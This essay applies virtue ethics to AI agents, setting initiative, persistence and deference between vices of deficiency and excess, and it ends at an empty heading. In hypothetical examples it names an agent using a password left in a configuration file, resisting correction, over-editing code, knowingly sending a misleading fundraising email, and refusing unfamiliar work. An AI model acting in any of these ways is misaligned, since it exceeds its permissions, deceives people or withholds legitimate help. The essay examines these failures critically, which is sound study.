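# Agentive virtues for AI systems: initiative, persistence and the right amount of autonomous drive

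## What agentive virtues are and where the idea comes from

Agentive virtues are the dispositions that make an agent good at pursuing its ends. Human examples include initiative, persistence and resourcefulness, which people admire in an explorer or a colleague largely regardless of that person's goals. An agent, in this sense, is a system that chooses actions over several steps to bring about some outcome. That outcome is its end, whether set by the system's designers, its users or the system itself. The philosopher Kari Coleman called one group of virtues "agentive" in "Android Arete" (*arete* is Greek for excellence or virtue), a 2001 article that proposed a virtue ethic for computational agents.

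Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding agent to repair one failing test. The programmer is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts and whose instructions it gives weight to. She has permitted the agent to read and edit the files in one folder. This permission sets its authorised scope, which is the actions, tools and resources it may use for the task. The agent's autonomous drive is how strongly it pursues the repair without further prompting, approval or help. An agent with very little drive stops at the first error message and asks what to do. One with far too much might rewrite half the program, or use a password that somebody left in a configuration file, to make the test pass. The behaviour the programmer wanted is harder to describe than either failure, and it would be different if she had gone home for the weekend and could not be reached.

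### Excellence, function and the mean

In the broadest sense, a virtue is an excellent disposition and a vice is a defective one. Ohlhorst takes these definitions from Aristotle in *Virtues for AI*, a survey of the kinds of virtue an AI system could have. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, or to bring about a certain result, in a certain kind of situation. Calling a disposition excellent requires a standard, and philosophers disagree about where that standard comes from.

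One very old view is that a thing's virtues are the qualities that help it perform its function. A knife is for cutting, so sharpness is a virtue in a knife. *Artificial virtuous agents* (Stenseke, 2021) traces this example to Plato's *Republic*, where a thing's function (*ergon*) is whatever it alone can do, or does better than anything else. The paper connects the example with Aristotle's view that the good of anything with a function lies in that function. Stenseke concludes that a companion robot for elderly people and a self-driving car need different virtues because they do different work. The same reasoning applies to how much initiative each should take. A companion robot may be doing its job when it starts a conversation nobody asked for, but a car is not doing its job when it sets off for a destination nobody asked for.

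Within reason, a sharper knife is a better knife. But Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that each virtue of character is a mean, the right amount of something for the situation, between a vice of deficiency and a vice of excess. Courage lies between cowardice and rashness, and generosity between meanness and wastefulness. If an agentive virtue such as persistence is like sharpness, engineers should build in as much of it as they can, but if it is like courage, training a system to have more of it will make the system worse past some point.

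The mean is the amount that suits the agent and the occasion, which is not necessarily the midpoint between two extremes. In Aristotle's example, if ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds too little, a trainer would not conclude that everybody should eat six, which would be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. An AI agent with its persistence fixed at a moderate level, say an hour per task, would likewise miss the mean most of the time, because an hour is too long for an impossible task and too short for one that takes a day. The two vices can also lie at different distances from the virtue. Aristotle thought rashness was closer to courage than cowardice is. If an AI agent has access to someone's bank account, too much initiative is probably worse than too little. Aristotle also held that some acts, such as theft and murder, have no right amount.

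Finding the mean takes practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to judge which ends are worth pursuing and what a particular situation requires. Stenseke explains that this ability comes from experience of particular cases, which is why Aristotle thought the young lacked it. For the same reason, critics complain that virtue ethics offers no procedure anyone could write down. The complaint has less force against agentive dispositions than against justice or kindness, because whether to try a task again depends partly on the chance of success and the price of the attempt. A calculation can therefore replace some of the judgement Aristotle relied on, but somebody still has to decide what success is worth and which harms count against it.

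### Coleman's computational agents

Coleman's "Android Arete" started from computational agents rather than computers as tools, which raises the question of what the agents themselves should be like, as well as how people ought to use them. She sorted the virtues of these agents into four categories (agentive, social, environmental and moral) and treated each category as a spectrum between two extremes.

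The moral category is only one of the four, so on this scheme a computer can be excellent at getting things done without anyone having to call it morally good. The spectrums recall Aristotle's mean, but his paired vices belong to a single trait, such as courage, whereas Coleman's extremes mark the ends of a whole category.

Coleman also takes up the change of metaphor in another paper, about who is to blame for computer errors. In its abstract, she points out that computers already advise, decide and act, which are roles people traditionally look to when they assign blame. She argues that thinking of computers as tools makes it hard even to conceive of building a responsible one, and suggests thinking of them as children instead. She also proposes understanding autonomy as competence rather than choice. A machine's degree of autonomy would then depend on what it can do, and people could assess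 it without first settling whether the machine has free will.

Ohlhorst reports that Coleman judges a computer's virtues by how they serve human wellbeing. Coleman does not regard AI systems as possible subjects of moral value, so she does not use their own flourishing as the standard. She also expects most of their virtues to serve their users' instrumental goals.

Okamoto (2023), in *Clockwork Courage*, sets out the obvious objection to this way of talking. The purpose of a hammer is to drive nails, and one that drives them well is an excellent hammer, but however excellent it gets it will never be an ethically excellent hammer. If a robot's virtues consist in fulfilling the purpose for which people built it, they would seem to have nothing to do with ethics either. That is a real difficulty for anyone who hopes to build moral machines. Against agentive virtues it does very little, because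 nobody needs to claim that an agent which recovers well from its errors is morally admirable for doing so. (Whether effectiveness in the service of a bad end still deserves the name of virtue is another matter.)

Okamoto's own solution is to grant robots "virtual virtues". These have the same purpose-directed structure as human virtues, but they serve the wellbeing of the people the robot's actions affect rather than the happiness of their possessor. This is close to the standard that Ohlhorst finds in Coleman. A robot's drive can be excessive by that standard even when it gets the task done faster, if the speed harms other people.

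### Domain, norm and mode

Ohlhorst's classification helps place agentive virtues more exactly. He sorts virtues by domain (the field in which they are excellences), norm (what makes them excellences) and mode (how they deliver the excellence).

Ohlhorst distinguishes moral, epistemic, aesthetic and practical domains of virtue. A practical virtue is a disposition to fulfil some goal, function or purpose excellently, such as sharpness in a knife or foresight in a person. Ohlhorst concedes that the practical domain is controversial, because its values are purely instrumental, but he also calls it the most versatile. Agentive virtues belong to this domain. The word "practical" can mislead here, because practical wisdom includes judging whether an end is worth pursuing, while a practical virtue in Ohlhorst's sense is only a disposition to achieve a given end well.

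Hardly anyone has worked on this domain for machines. In Ohlhorst's table of existing proposals for artificial virtues, nearly every row has an entry in the moral column, while the practical column lists only Coleman and two contributions to a debate about trustworthy AI.

Norms fall into two families, agent-based and value-based. Agent-based accounts start from the idea of an excellent agent. They take certain virtues as basic, copy an admirable exemplar, or ask whether the agent's capacities work well. Value-based accounts start from some good that the virtue serves, which may be an external value, the agent's own flourishing, or the harmony of a community. Ohlhorst places Coleman in both families because Coleman relies on a catalogue of virtues, which is agent-based, and aims them all at human wellbeing, an external value.

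For existing systems, Ohlhorst prefers to start from their capacities. One of his examples is IBM's Watson, as used for cancer diagnosis. Such a system is reliable, if at all, on the kind of data its training covered. On other data it may produce arbitrary output, because it is not sensitive to its own limits. Ohlhorst does not spell out what this implies for drive, but adding initiative to such a system would be dangerous. The same amount might suit a system that notices when it has reached its limits, so the right level of a disposition depends partly on what else the system can do.

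The distinction between reliabilist and responsibilist modes of virtue comes from the theory of knowledge. A reliabilist virtue is excellent because it reliably achieves good results in its domain, as when a skilled archer, trying in the right conditions, hits the target. A responsibilist virtue is one that an agent acquires and maintains, or exercises, from good motives. It does not have to achieve results reliably, although the philosopher Linda Zagzebski has objected that a disposition that never achieves its aim can hardly be called virtuous. To assess persistence, a reliabilist asks how often carrying on leads to success without unacceptable drawbacks, while a responsibilist asks whether the agent carries on because it sees good reason to.

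Ohlhorst thinks Ernest Sosa's account is the most promising for AI. Sosa defines a competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries. Success alone does not prove competence, so he assesses whether an attempt succeeds (accuracy), whether it comes from the competence (adroitness), and whether it succeeds because it comes from the competence (aptness). If one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back to the target, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because the archer's skill does not explain the hit. A coding agent that makes haphazard changes until one happens to fix a bug has also succeeded, but its success is weak evidence of how it will handle the next bug. Anyone who measures persistence by counting finished tasks will overrate such agents.

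Sosa also allows for what he calls auxiliary competences, and the agentive virtues seem to fit best in this category. In Ohlhorst's illustration, curiosity does not produce true beliefs by itself, but it leads a person to climb a mountain from which they can see more. His machine example is a plugin that had ChatGPT check its response against Wikipedia before giving it. Similarly, persistence does not write code, but it keeps a system working long enough for its coding skill to make a difference, and initiative applies that skill to problems nobody had mentioned. If this is right, the value of an agentive disposition depends on the underlying skill, and persistence in a system that cannot do the job mostly produces more mistakes.

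Ohlhorst reads Coleman as an early competence reliabilist about both practical and moral virtue. He says so in a single sentence and doesn't argue for it separately, but his description of her view makes the reading fairly natural. If the standard is human wellbeing and most of the virtues serve users' goals, then a disposition counts as a virtue because of its results, and there is no need to examine the machine's motives. Her proposal to treat autonomy as competence also fits this reading.

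### How much of an agent a system has to be

A traditional virtue ethicist may find all this absurd, because virtues belong to agents and a computer program is not one. Ohlhorst sees two ways to respond. The conservative response gives up on agency for now and speaks only of reliabilist virtues, the kind a knife can have. The liberal response treats agency as a spectrum that includes even quite simple systems, and he observes that the wider debate has mostly gone this way. If agency requires only a limited ability to weigh reasons before deciding, then some existing software has it. He mentions LIDA, a computer model of human cognition, as a rudimentary case.

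The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* gives a more detailed graded account. It describes a system's agency as a profile with several dimensions: how goal-directed the system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it acts for reasons. For example, a chess program plans many moves ahead but can't affect anything beyond the board, while a thermostat changes the temperature of a room without planning. The account suits the study of agentive virtues because different dispositions require different parts of the profile. Persistence requires only a goal and an obstacle, while commitment makes little sense in a system that forms no plans.

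Paul Formosa and co-authors (2025) disagree. They argue that current AI systems, however sophisticated, lack genuine agency because they work within objectives that people have programmed into them and cannot authentically shape their own engagement with the world. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, object on related grounds and distinguish a machine's operations from voluntary action. This distinction is decisive for an Aristotelian because virtue shows itself in what an agent chooses.

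Ohlhorst himself is doubtful about the models of his day, such as the early versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Midjourney, which he says cannot reflect, plan or investigate. His claim about planning is now out of date, since systems commonly draw up a plan, use tools and revise their work over hours. Whether anything in these systems amounts to acting for reasons of their own is still as disputed as it was then.

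The reply to the deniers is that evaluation can do without genuine agency. Suppose that a certain system, when a login fails, goes looking for other credentials nine times out of ten. That is a fact about how it behaves. A principal who is deciding what access to give the system needs to know it, engineers can train against it, and it stays exactly as alarming if Formosa and his co-authors are right about agency. A disposition in this functional sense, a stable pattern of behaviour, is enough for saying that a system has too much or too little of something. (How stable the patterns in real models are is a question for experiments.)

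The reply does not justify praising or blaming AI systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* separates the debate over whether computers can be morally responsible from the question of when people may responsibly hand decisions over to them. Functional dispositions matter a great deal to the second question but do not help settle the first.

Okamoto discusses the philosopher Ryan Tonkens's example of a robotic clown that invents new acts and is kind to its audience, but whose makers will never let it resign. If the clown's autonomy were the kind that deserves to be called a virtue, keeping it in the circus would come close to slavery. A merely functional disposition does not by itself raise that worry, which is one advantage of claiming only that AI systems have such dispositions.

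### Five dispositions and their extremes

The table below divides autonomous drive into five dispositions. The list and the extremes are not Coleman's, and are included here to organize the discussion that follows. Each disposition has its own two extremes, as in Aristotle, rather than one pair for the whole category.

Persistence and commitment are the two agentive virtues most easily confused. A persistent agent keeps working when it meets outside obstacles, such as a failed tool or a refused request, while a committed agent keeps its goal despite its own second thoughts. An agent can have much more of one than the other, for instance if it works hard through every obstacle but keeps changing its goal.

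Deference belongs here because an agent that acts for a principal can be mistaken about what the principal wants, and accepting correction is then the quickest way back to the right end. It may look out of place because it restrains an agent's pursuit of ends, and judging by the names of Coleman's categories, it could equally be classed as "social". An overdriven agent has too little deference but too much of the other four dispositions (initiative, persistence, commitment and resourcefulness).

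| Disposition | What it is | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Starting useful actions that nobody explicitly asked for | Passivity: waits for instructions when the next step is obvious | Officiousness: takes steps that the principal did not want |
| Persistence | Continuing after failure or obstruction | Giving up at the first setback | Obstinacy: carries on when further effort is futile or harmful |
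| Commitment | Keeping a goal or plan without constantly reopening the question | Vacillation: drops or changes plans for no good reason | Rigidity: keeps to a plan that events have overtaken |
| Resourcefulness | Finding workable means when the obvious ones fail | Helplessness: knows one method and stops when it fails | Unscrupulousness: uses means outside the authorised scope |
| Deference | Accepting correction, refusal or shutdown from a principal | Wilfulness: resists or works around correction | Servility: goes along with instructions that are plainly mistaken or harmful |

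## When effectiveness counts as a virtue

Suppose a fraudster sets two AI agents to work emptying strangers' bank accounts. One gives up when the first bank rejects its forged request. The other rewrites the request, tries a different bank, and is still going a week later. The second agent is more persistent and resourceful, and it does much more harm. It seems odd to call a trait a virtue if everyone except the fraudster would be better off with less of it.

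Whether the dogged agent's persistence is an agentive virtue depends on the standard, and there are three main candidates. A disposition meets the success standard if it helps an agent achieve whatever end the agent has. It meets the authorisation standard if it helps the agent achieve the ends its principals authorised, within the scope they permitted. It meets the good-ends standard if it contributes to ends worth achieving. The dogged agent's persistence meets the success standard, and it meets the authorisation standard because the fraudster is the agent's principal and wanted exactly this, but it fails the good-ends standard.

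### A charity's fundraising agent

Fraud is an easy case because nobody doubts that the end is bad. Suppose instead that a charity supplying mosquito nets tells an AI agent to raise its donations, and the agent tests several email appeals on small groups of past donors. The best honest appeal brings in £2 per email. Another brings in £3 by claiming that an anonymous benefactor, who does not exist, will double every gift made before midnight.

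By the success standard, the agent should send the false appeal to the whole list, and dropping it would show a lack of drive because it would give up a third of the available money. This standard is attractive because anybody can apply it by counting donations, without arguing about ethics. A defender might add that lying is bad fundraising anyway, because donors who find out will stop giving. That may well be true, but it makes the case for honesty depend on the odds of getting caught.

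By the authorisation standard, the verdict depends on what the charity permitted. If its rules forbid misleading appeals, the agent should drop this one. If the director reads the draft, knows there is no benefactor and approves it anyway, the agent should send it. The case is harder if nobody mentioned honesty, because the words "raise our donations" cover the false appeal even though the director would probably be horrified to see it. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) quotes a 1960 warning about this gap from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in, its users had better be sure that the purpose they put in is the one they really want. Authorisation therefore has to mean something like what the principals would endorse if they saw what the agent was about to do, which is harder to establish than what they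 typed.

People who agree that an agent should serve good ends can still disagree about whether it may send the false appeal for mosquito nets. Someone who cares only about total welfare might send it, provided it did no lasting damage to trust, because the nets save lives and the deceived donors lose a few pounds each. The philosopher Philippa Foot rejected this kind of reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she thought that charity requires people to help others, but not by violating anyone's right to be free from interference, and that a just person cares about truth as well as welfare. On a view like hers, the donors have a claim to an honest email, and the agent may not violate it to provide more nets.

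If the honest appeal had raised the most money, it would have been the right choice under all three standards. Agents trained to different standards could behave identically for months, until a misleading appeal raised the most.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

The success standard measures what Aristotle calls cleverness in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the ability to do whatever leads to a goal one has set and to achieve it. He praises cleverness if the goal is noble and calls it mere smartness if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing.

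Aristotle argues that a bad person cannot have practical wisdom. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about the end, such as "what is best is such and such". Wickedness distorts a person's view of that premise, so a wicked person can reason from it without error and still go wrong. In an earlier chapter, he applies the same thought to deliberation. A clever bad man will get what he set out to get, so in a sense he calculated correctly, but he has got himself a great evil and nobody would say he deliberated well. Aristotle does recognise a lesser kind of good deliberation, which succeeds relative to some particular end, and this is all the success standard requires.

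Good deliberation in the full sense also requires the right manner and the right amount of time. Aristotle denies that someone deliberates excellently if they arrive at what they ought to do through a false premise about the means. He is discussing faulty reasoning, not wrongdoing, so the passage doesn't settle the case of the false appeal. It does imply that a large sum raised for mosquito nets is poor evidence that the agent deliberated well.

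In his chapter on natural virtue, Aristotle says that children and animals are born with some of the dispositions that make up courage or self-control. Without reason to guide them, these dispositions do harm, just as a strong body that moves without sight may stumble badly. A person can also have one natural virtue without another, whereas practical wisdom brings all the full virtues with it. Persistence in an AI system seems to be at best a natural virtue. Engineers can train a system to keep going without making it any better at noticing when it should stop, and the more persistent it is, the more damage it will do when it is wrong.

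Perhaps the principal could supply the missing wisdom. Aristotle considers a similar suggestion, that people who lack practical wisdom could simply obey someone who has it, just as people who want to be healthy follow medical advice without studying medicine. He replies in part that practical wisdom would be worth having even if it produced nothing, because it is the excellence of a part of the human soul. This doesn't obviously apply to a fundraising agent. Having a wise principal direct a clever agent is therefore more promising when the agent is a machine than when it is a person, and the authorisation standard is more or less based on that arrangement.

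The arrangement is hard to maintain when general instructions have to be applied to particular cases. In Aristotle's example, a man who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make anyone healthy than a man who just knows that chicken is wholesome. Similarly, a charity can order its agent never to mislead donors, but someone still has to recognise when a particular sentence about a benefactor is misleading. Unless the director reads every email, the agent has to do this. Either the agent has some practical judgement, or the principal has to supervise it so closely that its initiative is of little use.

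### The courage of a murderer

In her essay "Virtues and Vices" (1978), Foot asks whether a sordid murder, done for gain in circumstances that would frighten most people, could be an act of courage. *Philippa Foot and I Exchange Words*, a blogger's imaginary dialogue built from quotations of the essay, includes her first observation, that the murderer is certainly no coward. He lacks a defect that another villain might have had. But one defect can neutralise another, and Foot borrows Thomas Aquinas's remark that a blind horse is better off slow.

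Slowness is a defect in horses, even though a blind horse hurts itself less by being slow. Similarly, laziness is not a virtue in a fraud agent, even though it limits the damage the agent does. We can prefer criminals to be lazy and still count diligence as a virtue.

Foot argues that the murderer's courage is present in the murder but "not operating as a virtue". In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009), she compares the names of virtues with words like "poison" and "solvent". Arsenic is a poison, but it does not poison in every setting. Similarly, courage has the power to produce good action, but it does not have that effect in the murder. She thinks it is too quick to say that courage is not a virtue in the murderer, since the same courage may help him do many innocent or even good things for his family and friends.

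Critics have attacked Foot's view from both sides. A reader who commented on *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* objects that a Nazi who sacrifices himself for his cause shows something admirable, and that preferring one's enemies to be spineless is no reason to deny it. The blogger replies that Foot can allow that the Nazi exercises courage while denying that courage is functioning as it usually does, and that anyone who disagrees needs another account of how it usually functions. The blogger of *Philippa Foot and I Exchange Words*, by contrast, insists that the murderer has no courage at all, because courage is the capacity to do what is right despite fear, and that he is a coward who has given in to greed. Aquinas held a similar position, defining a virtue as a quality of which nobody can make bad use. Ray contrasts that definition with Foot's view in *A Fact About the Virtues*.

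Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "courage", and a neat definition doesn't seem a good enough reason to call a fearless killer a coward. For AI systems, what matters is whether to judge a trait by one use or by what it generally does. Foot's approach, which looks at what the trait generally does, seems better. If a general-purpose model helps thousands of people with spreadsheets and occasionally helps a fraudster, the fraud doesn't show that the model's persistence is a vice.

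But a trait's usual effects depend on where it operates. Okamoto cites the philosopher Julia Driver's definition of a moral virtue as a character trait that would systematically produce good "under normal circumstances". The normal circumstances for human courage are ordinary human life, while those for an AI model are set by its developers and customers. The same persistence could be a virtue in a model that schedules hospital appointments but not in a copy that a criminal group uses for phishing, even though both copies respond to a failed attempt in the same way.

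Unlike the parents of a fearless child, engineers can also try to make a system's drive depend on the purpose of the task, so that it works hard at legitimate tasks and drops fraudulent ones. This would work only as well as the system can tell the two apart, and fraudsters have good reason to make their tasks look legitimate.

Foot also argues that wisdom always operates as a virtue but prudence does not. In some people, prudence is an over-anxious concern for safety and propriety that prevents much good. Likewise, an AI agent that refuses anything unfamiliar may have a disposition that would be excellent elsewhere but only gets in the way of the job it has.

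### Virtues that serve any project

Philosophers sometimes call traits such as self-control and persistence executive virtues, because they help a person carry out almost any project, good or bad. Georg Henrik von Wright describes such traits in detail, though not under that name, in *Virtue*, a chapter of his Gifford Lectures. He holds that the role of a virtue is to stop passion from clouding a person's judgement about what is good or harmful. The brave man may feel intense fear, but he has learned to keep it from determining his choices, and the temperate man has learned to do the same with pleasure. Von Wright therefore finds it tempting to regard the various virtues as forms of self-control.

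Von Wright separates self-regarding virtues, such as courage, temperance and industry, from other-regarding ones, such as consideration and honesty. Courage is necessarily good for a brave man facing danger, but whether it is good for anyone else depends on how he happens to feel about other people. The courage of burglars, for example, can do their neighbours a lot of harm. Von Wright concludes that the value of courage is accidental from a social point of view.

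This explains why people are willing to call courage a virtue even in a villain, since it does at least serve the villain. Foot's early work has a similar thought. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, she compared the virtues to limbs, which everyone has reason to want because nearly every purpose requires them. (She included justice, which is much harder to defend on those grounds, and she later gave up the claim that morality coincides with self-interest.)

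A burglar's courage can at least be good for the burglar, but an AI system may have no good of its own. If it has none, its persistence cannot be good for it, and all the value of that persistence is accidental in von Wright's sense. There is then no reason to call the system's executive traits virtues unless they are connected to someone else's good.

Von Wright would deny that a machine could have virtues of self-control such as temperance. He thinks that a man who never feels the pull of pleasure can't be temperate, however temperately he acts, because he has had nothing to conquer. On that view, a system without feelings could only behave as if it had self-control. Still, something in a machine can play the part that passion plays in his account. If training has rewarded a fundraising agent heavily for donations, the agent may keep sending a lucrative appeal despite clear evidence that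 it misleads people. Whatever we call it, a disposition to give that evidence its proper weight would do for the agent what temperance does for a person tempted to overeat.

### Whose good sets the standard

If a thing's function determines its virtues, then whoever chooses the function also chooses the virtues. A fraudster could make dishonesty a virtue in a machine by building the machine to deceive. This is less of a problem for living things. In *Natural Goodness*, Foot describes a special form of evaluation that applies only to living things as living things, and she finds the same form in moral judgements. An AI agent is not alive, so on her account no such standard applies to it.

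Berberich and Diepold are more hopeful about finding a standard in the machine itself. They read Aristotle as saying that a living being's function lies in its own nature, and they think a machine with the same capacity for reason and character as a human would probably find its excellence in using that capacity well. Yet they also say that humans must ultimately define the moral standards for machines, while noting that not everyone accepts this. These two claims are in tension, because if a reasoning machine's excellence followed from its nature, humans could discover the standard but would not be free to set it.

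In *Virtuous AI?*, Tabaczek (2024) considers a minimal version of the Aristotelian and Thomist view, on which a virtue is a stable and reliable disposition to exercise some power in a way that improves the agent. This definition allows the end to be one that a constructor has chosen. Tabaczek imagines a text-correction program that begins to recognise words missing from its dictionary, and he thinks one could argue that it qualifies. He doubts that machines could have human virtues in the full sense, which for Aquinas involve wisdom about the highest causes and, in the case of moral virtue, emotions. The minimal definition is problematic because a fraud agent whose forgeries keep improving also meets it.

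According to Ohlhorst, Coleman's standard is human wellbeing, although she expects most of a machine's virtues to serve its users' goals. When those goals conflict with wellbeing, Coleman presumably has to put wellbeing first.

Okamoto aims his "virtual virtues" at the people a robot affects rather than at the robot itself. He reasons that engineers build moral machines because robots will act in situations where people can get hurt, not to create new bearers of moral claims. This standard is sensible, but he doesn't always keep to it. He counts a robot soldier's "clockwork courage" as a virtual virtue so long as it is useful to the robot's colleagues. This overlooks the people the robot is shooting at, who are also affected by its actions.

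Okamoto anticipates a related worry. Good marksmanship does not make a soldier virtuous, so why should any other excellence relative to a purpose? He replies that virtual virtues form a unity, as Aristotle's do. He argues that a robot needs a general ability to judge appropriately in any situation, since engineers could not reasonably design a separate virtue for each complicated social situation. This argument from convenience gives engineers a reason to want one general ability, but it does not show that the ability they get will include fairness to strangers.

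Neither authorisation nor wellbeing seems to be enough on its own. If authorisation were the only test, the dogged fraud agent's drive would count as excellent. A test of wellbeing alone would let the fundraising agent override the charity's rules whenever it calculated that a lie would buy enough nets, and that calculation might be wrong. It is more defensible to call a drive excellent when it serves authorised ends by authorised means, unless it does serious harm to other people. Reasonable principals will differ on how serious the harm has to be before the agent should refuse.

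### Tonkens and the virtue of the maker

On this position, an agent's virtues serve only other people's good, and Ryan Tonkens (2012) thinks it is wrong to make such an agent. Ohlhorst briefly reports the criticism that creating such agents would not itself be virtuous, and Okamoto sets it out more fully. Examples are the robotic clown that may never resign and a brave robot soldier that may never leave the army. Parents would be wrong to fix their child's whole life in this way, so designers who did this to machines they want to be virtuous would violate the norms they are trying to instil.

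Okamoto's main reply is that the objection works only if the robot is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally. Human virtue aims at its possessor's happiness, and something that can be happy is a moral patient. Virtual virtues aim at the happiness of others, so a robot can have them without being something that anyone could enslave.

The reply correctly identifies what gives the objection its force, but it doesn't show that confining a given robot to its purpose is acceptable. The purpose of a disposition doesn't settle whether its possessor can be harmed. Someone could design a being whose every trait served other people and who still suffered. Confining that being to its purpose would be as bad as Tonkens says, and the purpose of its virtues would not excuse it. The reply therefore works for any system that has no interests, but virtue theory cannot determine whether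 a system has any.

Okamoto also borrows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's point that whether an action is permissible does not depend on the agent's intention. He says engineers and planners need not be virtuous for their project to be acceptable. This seems to miss Tonkens's complaint that a virtuous person would not do such a thing, because a virtuous person would avoid many permissible acts.

### Virtue and competence

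A sceptical engineer might find this vocabulary unnecessary. People who build AI systems already measure competence, and "agentive virtue" could be just another name for the competence to get things done. Sosa defines a competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries, which seems to cover most of what people want from a persistent agent.

Aristotle supplies a test for telling skills from virtues. In an art, a person who goes wrong on purpose is preferable to one who does so by accident, but in practical wisdom and the virtues the reverse is true. Foot uses the same test in "Virtues and Vices", where she points out that a deliberate spelling mistake does not count against someone's skill at spelling, but a deliberate injustice counts against their justice. Similarly, if a coding agent could have fixed a bug but stopped after one attempt, that counts against its persistence but not its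 programming skill, because persistence depends on whether the agent keeps going when it can.

Competence is what a system can do, while an agentive virtue also covers when it acts and when it stops. Von Wright supports this distinction by noting that a good chess player has to be good at chess, but a brave man doesn't have to be good at any particular activity, and there is no "art of 'couraging'" for him to excel in. He also points out that the right choice for someone with a virtue need not look like an exercise of it. A courageous man sometimes retreats, and an industrious man sometimes takes a day off. Retreating is never an act of courage, but a man who could not bring himself to retreat when he should would be less courageous. An agent's persistence likewise includes its readiness to abandon a hopeless job, so a test that only counts how often it carries on will miss part of the disposition.

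The engineer can reasonably reply that knowing when to stop is another competence. A system can be better or worse at estimating its chance of success, and this can be measured with a benchmark. The same goes for recognising a misleading email. Much of what looks like virtue in a machine is probably second-order competence of this kind, and engineers should treat it as such where they can.

An agent can make a correct judgement and still fail to act on it. Suppose someone shows the fundraising agent its own email and asks whether it is misleading. The agent correctly answers that it is and explains why, but the next morning it sends the email to 50,000 people. More training in recognising deception would not help, because the agent is already excellent at that. It lacks the disposition to stop when it recognises deception in its own work.

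How much this gap matters depends on the standard. By the success standard, an agent that knowingly sends the false email has no defect unless the lie costs the charity money, so "virtue" means little more than "competence" and the engineer is more or less right. By the other two standards, an agent can be defective even if its fundraising record is excellent.

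## Initiative and asking first

An agent can notice something useful to do and still be wrong to do it. Suppose the coding agent is fixing its one failing test when it finds the same bug in the same folder, in a function nobody has mentioned. The agent has permission to edit the file, but the programmer may be rewriting the function herself or prefer to review one change at a time.

To use initiative well, an agent must notice a need its principal has not stated, estimate whether the principal wants it met, and choose whether to act, ask or do nothing. *ProactiveVA* (2025), a paper on an AI assistant for analysing data in charts, gives a common definition of proactivity as anticipating a user's needs, acting without a command, and aiming the help at the user's goals. An agent could do all of this and still be a nuisance, because people often need things done that they would rather do themselves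 or leave until later.

An agent with too little initiative is passive. For example, it repairs a failing test but doesn't mention another bug it noticed. Asking needless questions is part of the same vice, because an agent that asks whether the repaired test should pass is handing back a decision the programmer had delegated.

Too much initiative makes an agent officious. Anthropic's (2025) system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes a mild form of this. When asked for one specific change to a piece of code, the model tended to clean up the code more broadly. The tidier code may well be better, but the programmer now has to check, say, forty changed lines instead of one. The damage can be worse when the agent manages someone's private life. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of AI personal assistants, warns that an agent that infers too much may act beyond the user's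 intent or expose private information.

### Horvitz's thresholds

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) treated the choice between waiting, asking and acting as a problem of expected utility. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, used as his test case LookOut, a program that worked alongside the company's email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar and filled in its best guess.

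Horvitz's rule is that a program should act on its own only if acting has a higher expected value for the user than not acting. To apply the rule to the unmentioned bug, let *p* be the probability that the programmer wants it repaired, and suppose the outcomes have these values for her:

| Choice | If she wants the repair | If she does not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −20 | 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20 |
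| Ask | 8 | −2 | 8*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking beats doing nothing when 10*p* − 2 > 0, or *p* > 0.2. Acting beats asking when 30*p* − 20 > 10*p* − 2, or *p* > 0.9. The agent should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.9, and act when it is above 0.9.

If the agent could not ask, it should act whenever *p* was above two thirds, where 30*p* − 20 equals 0. When it can ask, it should do so instead of staying silent if *p* is between 0.2 and two thirds, and instead of acting if *p* is between two thirds and 0.9. An agent that asks more is therefore not always more timid.

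In this example, asking a question means a loss of 2 whatever the answer, because it takes up the programmer's time. An unwanted repair means a loss of 20. The agent should skip the question only when the expected loss from a mistake, 20(1 − *p*), is less than 2. Suppose the company's payment system also uses the file, so that an unwanted edit would mean a loss of 200. The expected loss is then 200(1 − *p*), which is below 2 only when *p* is above 0.99. The lower threshold stays at 0.2 because nothing about the question has changed.

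Making mistakes easy to undo has the opposite effect. If the agent puts the extra repair in a separate change that the programmer can discard with one click, the loss from an unwanted repair might be only 4, and the agent may go ahead once *p* passes 0.5. A designer who wants an agent to take more initiative can often achieve this more safely by adding an undo button than by making the agent bolder.

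Horvitz expected the thresholds to change with the user's circumstances. Unwanted help is more disruptive when someone is concentrating on another task, so the program should be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come, so the program should be less cautious. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) lists similar considerations for present-day systems: timing, confidence, stakes, reversibility and what the user intends.

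Agents also have options between asking and acting. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing an appointment. Horvitz's principle was that a program in doubt should do less but do it correctly. A research agent can also state an assumption and proceed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes this response to a vague request from asking a question and from not noticing the vagueness. Proceeding on a stated assumption saves the user a wait, but it only helps if the user reads the assumption before relying on the answer.

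### Bad estimates, tired principals and other people

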